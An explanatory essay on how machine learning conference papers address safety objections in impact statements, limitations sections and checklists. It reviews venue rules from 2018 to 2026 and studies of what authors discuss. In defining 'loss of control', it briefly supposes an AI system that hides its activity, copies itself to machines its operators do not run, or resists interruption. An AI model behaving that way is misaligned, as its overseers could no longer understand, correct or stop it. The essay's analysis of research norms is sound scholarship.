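# How capabilities research papers handle safety objections in their own text

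## Safety objections and the places where a paper can answer them

Capabilities research is work whose main result lets AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Researchers publish much of it in conference papers, many of which contain a few sentences on the harm the work might do. Measurements can settle a team's claim that its new image generator makes more realistic pictures than earlier ones. A reader who fears that people will use the generator to fake photographs of politicians does not dispute those measurements, and has more reason to worry if they are accurate.

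A safety objection is a reason to think that a piece of research raises the risk of serious harm, and that its authors should therefore change it, restrict it or not do it. Authors can answer an objection in the discussion at the end of the paper, in a section on limitations, in a statement on the work's effects on society, or in a form that they submit with the paper. Since 2020, the large machine learning conferences have made rules about most of these places and have changed those rules several times.

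### Which papers count as capabilities research

The definition classifies a paper by its main result, whatever its authors' motives. This matters for training methods whose inventors wanted models to obey. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. A model that does what people ask is easier to control in one sense, and it is also a better product. If a paper's main finding is that users prefer the new model or that it completes more of their requests, the paper is capabilities research, even if its introduction is all about safety. A paper doesn't qualify if it mainly shows that the model now refuses to help with a poisoning and is otherwise no better than before. Some papers report both kinds of result, and then the label depends on which one is presented first. This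 is a weakness in the definition, but not a very serious one, because the label doesn't imply that a paper is unsafe, and a capabilities paper may face only weak safety objections.

Efficiency methods are the other awkward case. A new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, might reach the same accuracy in half the computing time. No system can do anything new when the paper appears, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can now train a larger model, and a group that could not afford the training before can start. This is why the definition includes doing the same thing at lower cost.

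The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, uses a different standard. Its author guidelines suggest that a paper on better generative models might mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic optimizer need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. The guidelines also list making machine learning more efficient and accessible as a possible way to reduce harm. An author who follows them can therefore leave out the objection to an efficiency method and even count the method as a benefit to safety. This position has some merit, since more efficient training saves electricity and lets poorer universities examine models that only companies could afford, but it also lowers costs for people who make deepfakes.

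The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) sorts submissions by topic, such as optimization or reinforcement learning, and NeurIPS (2026) sorts them by type of contribution, such as theory or negative results, so neither separates capabilities research from other work. Researchers who count passages on harm have mostly sampled from all machine learning papers or all language processing papers. Their percentages therefore cover work such as proofs about old algorithms and tools for hospitals, and the percentage for capabilities papers alone could be higher or lower.

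### What a safety objection is not

A speech-to-text system can raise four kinds of concern. If the authors tested it only once and gave no error bars, a reviewer may make a technical criticism, which challenges the evidence for the claim. The authors may acknowledge a limitation, such as the system failing on technical jargon, which would make it a poor source of captions for lectures. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, uses nearly this example in its guidance. If the authors recorded people without their consent, they have a research-ethics problem even if nobody ever uses the system. The safety objection might be that a government could use the system to transcribe every phone call in the country. That could happen even if the study were flawless, the system worked perfectly, and every speaker in the training data had signed a consent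 form.

ACL Rolling Review asks authors separate questions about limitations, potential risks, consent and ethics board approval. It adds that a board's approval does not remove the need to discuss the work's impact on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) explains that an institutional review board looks mainly at a study's direct effects on its human subjects, and does so before the study begins. Harm from later applications is therefore largely outside the board's job.

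A limitation can become a safety objection. An error on jargon in lecture captions wastes a student's time, but the same error in a dictated prescription can kill a patient. Authors who write only that their system "makes errors on medical terms" state the limitation and leave the reader to work out the harm. Counting every limitations section as a discussion of harm would therefore overstate how many papers discuss it.

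A safety objection combines a claim about danger with a claim about what the authors should do, and people can accept one without the other. Showing that someone could misuse a method does not show that the authors should withhold it, since publication may also help defenders or bring large benefits. Authors who write only that someone could misuse their method have conceded the danger without giving a reason for going ahead.

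### Five kinds of objection

NeurIPS suggests that authors consider harm from a technology working as intended, giving wrong results, or being misused. Objections to capabilities research go beyond these three sources of harm, and it helps to separate five kinds.

Misuse is deliberate harm by a person who uses the result. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook mentions theft, fraud, harassment and the impersonation of public figures, and the conference refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Misuse objections tend to get stronger as systems improve, because an ability that helps honest users usually helps dishonest ones too. Critics and authors disagree mostly about how much a paper adds to what a criminal could already do.

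Malfunctions cause harm that nobody wants, as when a system gives a wrong diagnosis or a warehouse robot fails to see a worker. Authors can fairly reply that a more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but this reply is incomplete because people give better systems more to do. If a new method cuts the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent and use of the system triples, the number of errors rises by half.

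Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably understand, correct or stop an AI system. After an ordinary malfunction, the operators find the fault and retrain the system or switch it off. In a loss of control those remedies fail, for instance because the system hides what it is doing or has copied itself to machines its operators do not run. Objections about loss of control apply mainly to general methods that let systems improve themselves, work for long periods without supervision, or reason in a form people cannot read. A critic may not be able to point to a harmful application of such a method.

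The conferences' lists of concerns do not cover the loss-of-control objection well. The NeurIPS code covers safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. It has no entry for loss of control, though an author could raise it under "side effects" in the safety entry. An ICML reviewer worried about it would have to choose between "inappropriate potential applications" and "other" on the review form. The code of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) comes closest, with instructions for researchers to analyse the emergent properties of systems and report signs of system risks.

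A paper can cause harm by speeding up competition between developers. Suppose a company publishes a way to halve the cost of training. Its rivals adopt the method, and because each expects the others to release a new model sooner, each cuts the time it had set aside for testing. This harm can occur without any misuse or malfunction. The objection is hard to prove against a single paper because it depends on what the rivals were planning and whether they would soon have found the method themselves. The NeurIPS code, the ICML categories and the ICLR code do not include it.

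Diffuse harm to society spreads over many people or builds up slowly, so no single event reveals it. Examples are lost jobs, the electricity that large models use, and hiring software that turns away the same sort of applicant at a thousand firms. The conferences' lists cover much of this. ACL Rolling Review also asks whether a study gives some languages too much attention at the expense of others. Assigning a share of the harm to one paper is difficult.

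A single result can raise all five objections, so an impact statement that answers only one leaves four unanswered. For example, a cheaper way to train agents that write software could help criminals break into computers. The agents could also delete a customer's data by mistake, or work unsupervised for so long that nobody can follow what they have done. Rival companies could rush to release their own agents, and junior programmers could lose work.

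### How a conference decides on a paper

In machine learning, annual conferences serve much the same purpose as journals in other sciences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR take papers from the whole field. A paper on language usually goes first to ACL Rolling Review, named after the Association for Computational Linguistics. Authors submit to a common pool, receive reviews, and then offer the paper to a particular conference.

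ICML 2026 is a typical example. Authors had until 28 January to upload a main text of up to eight pages, plus unlimited references and appendices. Reviewing was double-blind, so reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. ICML aimed for three reviews of each paper. Many reviewers were also authors, because almost every submission needed one qualified author who agreed to review.

ICML reviews were due on 12 March. Reviewers rated soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gave the paper an overall score from 1 to 6. Under significance they considered, among other things, whether the paper advances "capabilities", so the same property that prompts a safety objection also counts in the paper's favor. Authors could answer the reviews in writing but could not upload a revised paper. The reviewers then conferred with an area chair, the researcher in charge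 of a group of papers, and authors learned the decision on 30 April. Those whose papers were accepted prepared a final "camera-ready" version for publication.

Reviewers can raise possible harms in two ways. The review form has a field on limitations and negative societal impact, where a reviewer writes "yes" if the authors have discussed both adequately and suggests improvements if they have not. This field is not scored separately, but ICML includes unaddressed ethical considerations in its descriptions of the lowest overall scores. A reviewer can also raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to a separate committee for comment. At ICML and NeurIPS, the committee's ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, regardless of the paper's scientific quality.

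Both conferences tell reviewers to reward authors who are frank about harm, but authors may not trust reviewers to do so. NeurIPS acknowledges in its guidelines that authors might fear rejection if they are completely honest about limitations, and answers that it would be worse if reviewers found the limitations first.

While a decision is pending, ICLR publishes the anonymous reviews, lets anyone with an account comment under their own name, and lets authors revise the paper. An outsider can therefore raise a safety objection before the decision, and the authors can change the text in response. ICML keeps submissions closed to the public during review.

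Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished their research by the time they submit a paper, so a reviewer can change the write-up more easily than the project. The method may also be public already, since all four venues let authors post their papers online before a decision. In that case, rejecting the paper on safety grounds denies its authors a publication but leaves the method available to everyone.

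### What each part of a paper is for

Authors interpret their results in the discussion, near the end of a paper. None of the four venues prescribes its contents. NeurIPS lets authors put remarks on societal harm anywhere, including the introduction and the supplementary material. Where they put them affects who reads them, since reviewers at ICML and ICLR don't have to read the appendices.

A limitations section covers what the study did not show or cannot do. ACL Rolling Review strictly limits the section to that purpose and forbids new experiments or analysis there. NeurIPS suggests that authors state their strong assumptions, explain what would follow if those assumptions failed, and say if they tested a method on only a few datasets.

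A broader impact statement, or impact statement, discusses the work's possible effects on society. It is the most natural of these parts in which to answer a safety objection, because it covers consequences and gives authors room to argue.

A paper checklist, which is a list of questions on research practice, gives authors much less room. At NeurIPS, they answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a justification of a sentence or two. One question covers limitations, another covers negative societal impacts, and a third covers safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. A "yes" on societal impacts means that the paper discusses them somewhere, but doesn't show that the discussion is good. A "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection.

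Position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do instead of reporting new results, also have an alternative-views section, where authors describe and answer opposing views. ICML requires this section. Ordinary capabilities papers don't have one. Their authors may have to mention harm, but nobody requires them to set out the best case against their own work.

### The rules from 2018 to 2026

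The modern rules go back to a 2018 blog post, *It's Time to Do Something*, by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues at the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that computer scientists describe their work through "rose-colored glasses" and proposed that peer reviewers use their gatekeeping power to require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable impacts, good and bad. As worded, the proposal would make researchers disclose potential harm without requiring them to avoid it. Two years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quoted the proposal at length and observed that writing about the negative impact of one's own work was still not the norm in computer science.

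In 2020 NeurIPS became the first of the four venues to act on the idea. It required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and told authors to cover positive and negative outcomes. According to Prunkl and colleagues, authors whose work was very theoretical could opt out by writing that the discussion did not apply to them. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but the conference did not reject papers for the statement alone.

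*Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in that first year of ethics review, the program chairs sent ethics reviewers 13 of over 9,400 full submissions. They chose only papers that had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data.

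The stand-alone statement was required for one year. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs for 2021, replaced it with the checklist because they had concluded from a survey and a workshop that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. They also hoped that a form inside the paper template would make authors think about these matters while writing. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper.

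The old statement did not count toward the page limit, but the new discussion did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize societal impacts in the extra space. They did not reserve the page for that purpose, so authors had to choose between using the space for a paragraph on harm and using it for another experiment.

EMNLP, a large annual conference on language processing, next required a section titled "Limitations" in papers for its December 2022 meeting. It rejected, without review, any paper that lacked the section. The rule, in ACL's *Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing EMNLP 2022*, applied to papers due in June 2022. ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) listed the section among the year's innovations. ACL Rolling Review kept the section optional until its December 2023 review cycle.

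In its 2023 guidelines, ICML asked authors whether they had discussed negative societal impacts, a question it took from the NeurIPS checklist. In 2024, ICML papers carried an impact statement, and ICML told authors who used copyrighted data to address this in the statement.

NeurIPS meanwhile softened its wording on mitigation. In 2022 it told authors who found negative impacts that they "should" also discuss mitigation, and its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* likewise said a submission should include that discussion. The 2026 guidelines use "could" instead.

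The table gives the rules for papers submitted in 2026. For ICLR, these are the rules for the 2027 conference, whose deadline was in September 2026.

| Venue | What authors must supply | What they may add on harm | Does the text on harm count toward the page limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist, including questions on limitations, societal impacts and safeguards | A discussion anywhere in the paper | Yes |
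| ICML | Impact statement before the references | A longer discussion in the statement | No |
| ICLR | Acknowledgement of the code of ethics; statement on the use of AI tools | Ethics statement of up to one page | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | Limitations section; checklist, including a question on potential risks | Section on ethical considerations | No |

Only ICML requires every paper to include a passage on consequences, and it lets many authors use a ready-made sentence. ICML's *Research Ethics* also excuses authors from fully addressing the speculative risks of general-purpose methods, which include much capabilities research. ICLR requires authors to report their use of AI tools but lets them decide whether to discuss the harm their own AI work might do.

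Venues most reliably penalize papers that leave out a required part. NeurIPS rejects a paper without its checklist before review, and ACL Rolling Review does the same to a paper without a limitations section. Judging what authors write is harder, but ACL Rolling Review can also reject a paper before review for a misleading or incomplete checklist, and can reject one on ethical grounds if the authors don't adequately address legitimate concerns. Since 2025, EMNLP has published accepted papers with their checklist answers attached, a policy ACL Rolling Review set out in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*. NeurIPS also publishes the answers with the final paper.

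Because of these differences, how much readers can infer about the authors from a passage depends on the venue. A limitations section in a 2024 language paper shows that the authors followed a rule, while an ethics statement at ICLR shows that they chose to write one. Many may have done so because their data involved human subjects rather than because they feared what their method could do.

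## What impact statements discuss and what they leave out

Voluntary ethics statements reveal little about the researchers who didn't write one. The NeurIPS 2020 papers largely avoid this problem because the conference required an impact statement whether or not researchers were worried about their work. About a tenth used the opt-out that the conference allowed. The rest wrote a statement, usually a short paragraph, and two teams have studied these statements in detail.

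### Two studies of the same statements

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) carried out a thematic analysis of 300 of the statements. In this method, researchers typically note what each passage is about and then group their notes into themes, so they don't have to fix every category in advance. The themes covered how authors describe consequences (as good or bad, specific or vague, certain or doubtful), which areas they expect their work to affect, and which remedies they recommend.

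Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, used software to extract impact statements from the full proceedings of 1,898 papers. They removed common words such as "the" and "and", counted the rest, and listed the 30 most frequent words that they judged relevant to society. They also published the dataset, with each paper's subject area and its authors' affiliations.

Both studies are content analyses, which sort text into categories and count or compare them. The table shows their main results side by side. A dash means the topic is not on that team's list of main themes or words.

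| Topic | Share of 300 statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues | Occurrences in 1,898 statements, Ashurst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | – |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | "robust" 309, "adversarial" 296, "robustness" 260 |
| Privacy | 19.3% | "privacy" 403 |
| Environment | 10% | – |
| Interpretability | 10% | – |
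| Labor | 6.3% | – |
| Safety | – | "safety" 202 |

The percentages in the middle column show which topics authors wrote about, but not whether they expected harm. An author who promises that a method will save electricity and one who fears that it will waste electricity are both counted as writing about the environment. This matters most for efficiency, the most common theme, because authors seldom have reason to present it as a harm. In a capabilities paper, efficiency may also be the main result, so an author who writes that a new training method is more efficient and will therefore benefit society is repeating the abstract.

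A theme also counts once per statement, so half a sentence on privacy counts as much as two pages. The 300 statements are enough to measure common themes but not to rank those with similar counts. If the sample was random, the figure for bias could be off by four or five percentage points in either direction, so its lead over robustness (72 statements against 64) may be due to chance.

Counting words in every statement removes the sampling error, but it doesn't show how many statements used a given word. The statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 4,337 words, about as many as 26 average statements, and the totals include every repetition in it. The counts do set upper limits. "Safety" occurred 202 times, so it appeared in at most 202 statements, or 11 percent. "Malicious" occurred 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times, so they appeared in at most 6 and 4 percent of statements.

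Authors can also discuss a subject without naming it. If 19.3 percent of all the statements dealt with privacy, that would be about 366. The word "privacy" occurs 403 times, but people tend to repeat a word once they are on the subject, so those occurrences probably come from far fewer than 366 statements. If so, the human readers must have recognized the concern in other terms, such as "personal data", that a search for "privacy" misses.

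### More good news than bad

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors gave benefits and harms equal space. They took synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and counted them wherever the author had not negated them. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones, along with 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". One statement in five had no negative words, and nearly two in three had no synonym of "limitation".

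The team acknowledges that this word count is a crude proxy. It probably understates the optimism, because an author can say that a method could help hospitals without using any word on the positive list. It can also overstate it, since a warning about a high "false positive rate" could add to the positive total. A sentence about the damaging effects of a disease could add to the negative total, even though its point is that the new method detects the disease early.

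The gap between 4.6 and 3.6 is modest, and on its own it would be weak evidence that authors avoid bad news. Better evidence comes from Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read the statements and found that some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. NeurIPS had explicitly told all of them to cover both positive and negative effects.

### A close reading of 35 early drafts

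Before the conference, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read the impact statements in 35 accepted papers that were already available as preprints. Their paper, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, lists concerning and encouraging trends, with quotations. It does not report how often each trend appeared, and some authors may have rewritten their statements for the final version.

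Much of the criticism from Boyarskaya and colleagues concerns people whom authors overlook. Authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and called systems "reliable" or "secure" without specifying for whom. Some also treated technical progress as a social good in itself. One team wrote that machine learning for robotics "has potential of revolutionizing technology in the unprecedented way", a claim about the importance of robotics that leaves open whether anyone will be better off. Another acknowledged that its method might fail in extreme circumstances and confuse engineers, but was certain this would not harm society. Boyarskaya and colleagues also saw authors pass responsibility to users or weigh harms against unrelated benefits.

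Some authors named specific people who could lose out. One paper noted that its method might affect the jobs of crowdsourcing workers who label data by hand. Another discussed the dangers of its own improvements, including overreliance on fully automated methods.

Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to a lack of imagination, a phrase they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Their example is classifiers that detect whether a text is positive or negative, which developers first built to sort product reviews and people later used to predict suicidal intent. An author who thinks only about reviews will write a statement about shopping and leave out the errors that matter most, which will happen in a hospital or on a crisis line.

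They also object that some authors consider harm only when it involves war, government or "mass disaster", and so miss injuries to individuals. This doesn't show that catastrophes get much attention, because in the passages they quote on this point, authors mention large-scale harm only to deny that their work poses a risk of it. One statement describes the work as academic and free of foreseeable risks to "defense, security, and other sensitive fields".

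### Ethics statements in language processing

Researchers have done similar work on papers in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main language-processing conferences. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 statements from ACL 2021 by hand. They checked whether authors said who benefits from the technology, who might suffer if it works or if it fails, and whether the harm would fall more heavily on marginalized groups. This is a useful test of whether authors have considered the people affected, but it doesn't sort statements by issue, so a statement about fraud and one about mistranslated medical advice could get the same marks.

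Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection of 1,580 ethics statements from the Anthology and analyzed it by issue, comparing the concerns in the statements with a survey of the general public, according to Jinnath and Zhao (2026) in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Most of these statements were optional, unlike those from NeurIPS 2020, so the collection shows which concerns people raise when they choose to write about ethics, but not how common those concerns are among all authors.

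Jinnath and Zhao examined the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. On the checklist, authors state whether they discussed any potential risks of their work, such as bias, surveillance or use for both civilian and military ends. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53 percent of authors in the main track dismissed such risks. Some authors who answered "yes" cited a limitations section that contained only technical details. Jinnath and Zhao don't report how often this happened.

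### Which objections appear

Of the five kinds of safety objection, diffuse harm to society is the easiest to find in the 2020 statements. It covers three of their themes, bias, the environment and labor, and probably much of the discussion of privacy.

Authors also wrote about misuse, including malicious users and surveillance. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a statement that whether a method helps or harms "really depends on the motivation of the users". The low counts for "malicious" and "surveillance" suggest that passages on misuse are less common than those on bias. But authors can describe misuse in many other words, and neither team's main figures include a total for it.

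It is harder to tell how often the statements raise malfunctions as a safety objection. Robustness and reliability came up in about a fifth of the 300 statements, but an author can mention reliability to advertise that the system fails less than earlier ones, rather than to warn that it sometimes fails.

Neither of the NeurIPS 2020 studies lists competition between developers or loss of control as a theme. The omission of competition is perhaps unsurprising, since authors would have to say that their own good result might push rivals to cut corners, and few papers are important enough for this to be plausible. The omission of loss of control needs more careful interpretation, because authors do write about "safety", and a reader could take that word to include loss of control.

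### What authors mean by "safety" and "robustness"

A model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes. The change can be accidental, as when fog hides part of a road sign, or a deliberate attack, as when someone sticks tape on the sign to fool a self-driving car. Researchers call the deliberate kind "adversarial", so Ashurst and colleagues group that word with "robust" and "robustness".

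Robustness makes some malfunctions less likely, but it doesn't address the other objections and can strengthen them. A face-recognition system that resists adversarial changes also resists the make-up that a protester wears to avoid identification. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite work on preventing adversarial attacks as an example of research that authors present as innately good without considering its limits or unintended harms. Robustness also doesn't make a system easier to stop. An agent that continues its task whatever happens around it is robust, but its operators may have trouble interrupting it.

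The word "safety" can mean several things, and Ashurst and colleagues count it without separating its meanings. Other frequent words in the statements are "autonomous", "medical" and "robots", which suggests that many authors were thinking of preventing car crashes and misdiagnoses.

A later study, *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), makes its definition more explicit. The researchers collected about 102,000 arXiv preprints from 2014 to 2024. They labeled 1,000 sentences by hand for whether they expressed an ethical value or a concern with society, then trained a classifier on them to label the rest. One of their sample sentences is about designers having to weigh how natural a system seems against "the safety of its deployment". They classify this as a concern with AI safety, which they explain as transparent models, reliable outputs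 and possible misuse. That explanation covers two of the five kinds of objection and omits loss of control.

The later study took its categories partly from Ashurst and colleagues' work on the 2020 statements and partly from surveys of researchers' concerns, so a concern that was rare in 2020 was less likely to become a category. The study also counts any engagement with a social problem as societal, including a sentence about classifying hate speech that raises no worry about the classifier. By this broad standard, the main research question was societal in 12 percent of the papers. The share of papers containing an objection to their own results must be smaller, but the study doesn't measure it.

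### Nobody has counted loss of control

None of these studies of research papers counts how many authors mention loss of control, or catastrophic harm of any kind, and no other published count appears to exist. Some authors may well have mentioned loss of control. If 17 of the 1,898 NeurIPS statements did, a random sample of 300 would miss all 17 about one time in twenty. A larger sample might have included a few, but a few scattered remarks would not amount to a theme, and a word that occurs a few dozen times would not make a list whose last entry occurs 202 times. The two studies therefore support the conclusion that mentions of loss of control were uncommon in 2020, but they can't show whether there were any.

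Because Ashurst and colleagues published their dataset, someone could settle the question for 2020 with fairly little work. A keyword search would be a poor method because it would return many irrelevant papers. Searching for "catastrophic" would return papers on catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Searching for "control" would return papers about steering robot arms, and "alignment" would return papers about matching two images. Someone would have to read every hit to discard these and to separate authors who raise the danger from those who mention it only to deny it.

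*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, reports a sample of 1,060 descriptions of AI's negative effects that two of its authors sorted by hand. They put 38 of them (3.6 percent) under existential risks, a category they had to add to their original scheme, and 37 under discrimination and bias. In the 300 NeurIPS statements, by contrast, bias came up 72 times and loss of control wasn't a theme. The comparison is rough because one study counts effects and the other counts statements, the news study came several years later, and existential risk is narrower than loss of control in some respects and broader in others. But it does show that bias need not dominate a discussion of AI's harms, and that coders can find existential concerns when they have a category for them.

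Loss of control isn't among the risks that specialists in AI risk mention most often either. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks taken from the literature, lists five categories that more than half of its documents mention: unfair discrimination; loss of privacy; systems that lack capability or robustness; large-scale disinformation and surveillance; and a group that includes cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The last category covers catastrophic misuse, but none of the five is about an AI system that its operators can't correct or stop. Ordinary machine learning papers that discuss only bias, privacy and robustness leave out weapons and mass harm, but are otherwise fairly close to what specialists most often list.

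The instructions that authors now receive have the same emphasis. Neither the NeurIPS checklist nor the conference's code of ethics lists loss of control. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), which describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, reproduces the checklist's examples of negative impact, which are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, decisions that treat some groups unfairly, and threats to privacy and security. The same list appears in the checklist of *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026), so the wording has stayed in use through several generations of AI models.

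The list can't explain the 2020 statements, because it came with the later checklist and authors in 2020 had very little official guidance. It also doesn't prevent authors from going further. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), which examines AI systems that are supposed to build up libraries of reusable tools, answers the same checklist question by pointing to a section on future risks. The answer says that no immediate harm is expected, but that the section discusses precautions for research on self-improving systems. This one example shows only that the checklist allows such an answer.

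Many impact statements may also leave out loss of control because most papers at a large conference have no particular bearing on it. Someone who proves a theorem about sampling, or improves the detection of tumors in scans, can reasonably omit the subject. Moreover, few AI systems in 2020 could do anything for long without supervision. If only 1 paper in 100 raised a serious question about control, and 1 percent of all statements discussed it, then every author who needed to discuss it may have done so, or the discussion may have come from other papers. A percentage for the whole conference can't show which happened, so somebody would have to look at the papers to which the objection applies.

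### What carries over to capabilities papers

The same difficulty affects every figure in the table above, since none of the NeurIPS subject areas corresponds to capabilities research. For example, if a quarter of all the papers were on capabilities, the overall figure of 19.3 percent for privacy would mean that anywhere from 0 to 77 percent of the capabilities papers discussed it.

Differences between subject areas make some of this range more plausible than the rest, and a single figure for capabilities papers would hide them. Authors in theory and optimization opted out about a quarter of the time, compared with 2 percent in applications, and language-processing authors wrote roughly a third more than computer-vision authors, even excluding the GPT-3 statement. A paper on a stronger language model is therefore likely to discuss more consequences than the average paper, and one on a faster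 optimizer is likely to discuss fewer, although it is also capabilities research and may affect a wider range of systems.

Leaving out the theory papers wouldn't change the results much. They made up only 10 percent of the conference, so even if none of them had mentioned bias, the share of the remaining papers that did would be 27 percent, compared with 24 percent of all papers. The mix of topics within areas such as deep learning and reinforcement learning matters far more, but Ashurst and colleagues break down only opt-outs and length by subject area, not themes. They did find that the main themes were fairly consistent across regions and between universities and companies. This makes it less likely that capabilities papers from company laboratories raise a completely different set of concerns, although companies also publish other kinds of papers.

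Markus and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. Teams made up only of computer scientists, who probably write most capabilities papers, devoted 7.8 percent of their sentences to societal matters, compared with 20.9 percent for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. But the study covered only abstracts, introductions and conclusions, so it would have missed concerns raised only in an impact statement. It also excluded arXiv's separate machine learning category, where researchers post much of the work on general methods.

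Model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, are a more relevant sample because each describes a system that people can use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports 37,401 mentions of risk in 9,668 such cards. Merging duplicates left 3,588 distinct risks. Many were too vague to act on, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". The dangers of a specific product should be easier to describe than those of a theorem, yet many developers wrote warnings that would apply to almost any model.

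## The claim that a paper has no consequences to discuss

Developers who warn only that a model "makes mistakes" at least admit that something could go wrong. Other authors write that their work has no effects on society worth discussing, which would leave no basis for a safety objection. The claim comes in four forms.

The simplest form of this claim is the opt-out, which NeurIPS allowed in 2020. The shortest examples that Ashurst and colleagues found read only "Not applicable". An opt-out this short gives no reason, so a reader who disagrees has no argument to answer.

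Some authors say their paper has no consequences to discuss because it is theoretical, meaning that they have proved something about an algorithm and built nothing. NeurIPS allowed this reason in 2020, when it told authors they could opt out of discussing consequences if their work was "very theoretical". *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) quotes the biologist Lewis Wolpert on the principle behind it: "dangers and ethical issues only arise when science is applied in technology".

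Other researchers say their work is too general to have a particular use. A method for training any neural network could be used in a hospital or a missile, and its inventors can't predict which. NeurIPS also accepted this reason, for work "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen".

The last form is a two-sentence statement that ICML has supplied since 2024 and that authors may copy. It ends "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors who use it concede that their work has many potential consequences but don't name any.

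### How often authors make the claim

Ashurst and colleagues labeled 185 of the 1,898 NeurIPS 2020 statements as opt-outs, or 10 percent. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 as opt-outs. In one ambiguous statement, the authors wrote that their method "brings risk" and didn't elaborate. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would have given a total of 140 opt-outs (7 percent), and counting all of them would have given 214 (11 percent).

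The 60-word rule also counts an 80-word explanation of why a theorem can't hurt anyone as a statement, so the opt-out rate probably understates how often authors claim there are no consequences to discuss. Some authors reached a similar result by considering only new effects, or only immediate ones, such as those within the next six months.

The rate was highest in theory (25 percent) and optimization (24 percent), and lowest in the social aspects of machine learning (1 percent, or about one paper). But theory and optimization are small areas and together accounted for only about 80 of the 185 opt-outs. Most of the rest probably came from algorithms, deep learning, reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods, which mix capabilities research with other work.

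Even among theory papers, 75 percent included a statement, although NeurIPS had told theorists that they didn't have to write one. Some theorists may have used it to argue that their proofs were harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many found a consequence to discuss.

In 2021 NeurIPS no longer required an impact statement, so a theorist who saw nothing to discuss could leave it out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) studied 231 statements from that year, but because they were voluntary, they can't be used to calculate a comparable opt-out rate.

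### A sentence for authors to copy

ICML announced its impact statement for the 2024 conference together with a new ethics review committee, which it said would bring it closer to practice at ICLR and NeurIPS. Its call for papers told authors that they didn't need a substantial discussion if the consequences of their work were "well established when advancing the field of Machine Learning". They could then use the ready-made sentence word for word.

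ICML then encouraged authors to consider whether they had something to discuss after all, warning that the sentence "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". This gives authors a reason to be careful only if they expect a flag, and most can expect none. NeurIPS flagged 3.77 percent of its submissions for ethics review in 2023, according to a figure cited by Kou and colleagues. If ICML's rate is similar, about 96 percent of its submissions will never go to an ethics reviewer.

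Authors can also copy this claim with almost no effort. ICML's 2025 paper template included a ready-made sentence for the impact statement: "There are many potential societal consequences of our work ..." ICML told authors that in many cases this wording "will suffice", but warned that it would be apparent if the paper was later flagged for ethics review. For 2026, ICML corrected the grammar to "none of which" and kept both the permission and the warning.

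Jessica Hullman criticized the sentence in February 2024, the month in which authors submitted the first papers under the new rule. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, she found it "slightly amusing" because it matched what she would expect authors to think without any requirement: that their work matters enormously to society, but they have unfortunately run out of space to say how. Hullman had helped study the NeurIPS statements and considered many of them fairly vacuous.

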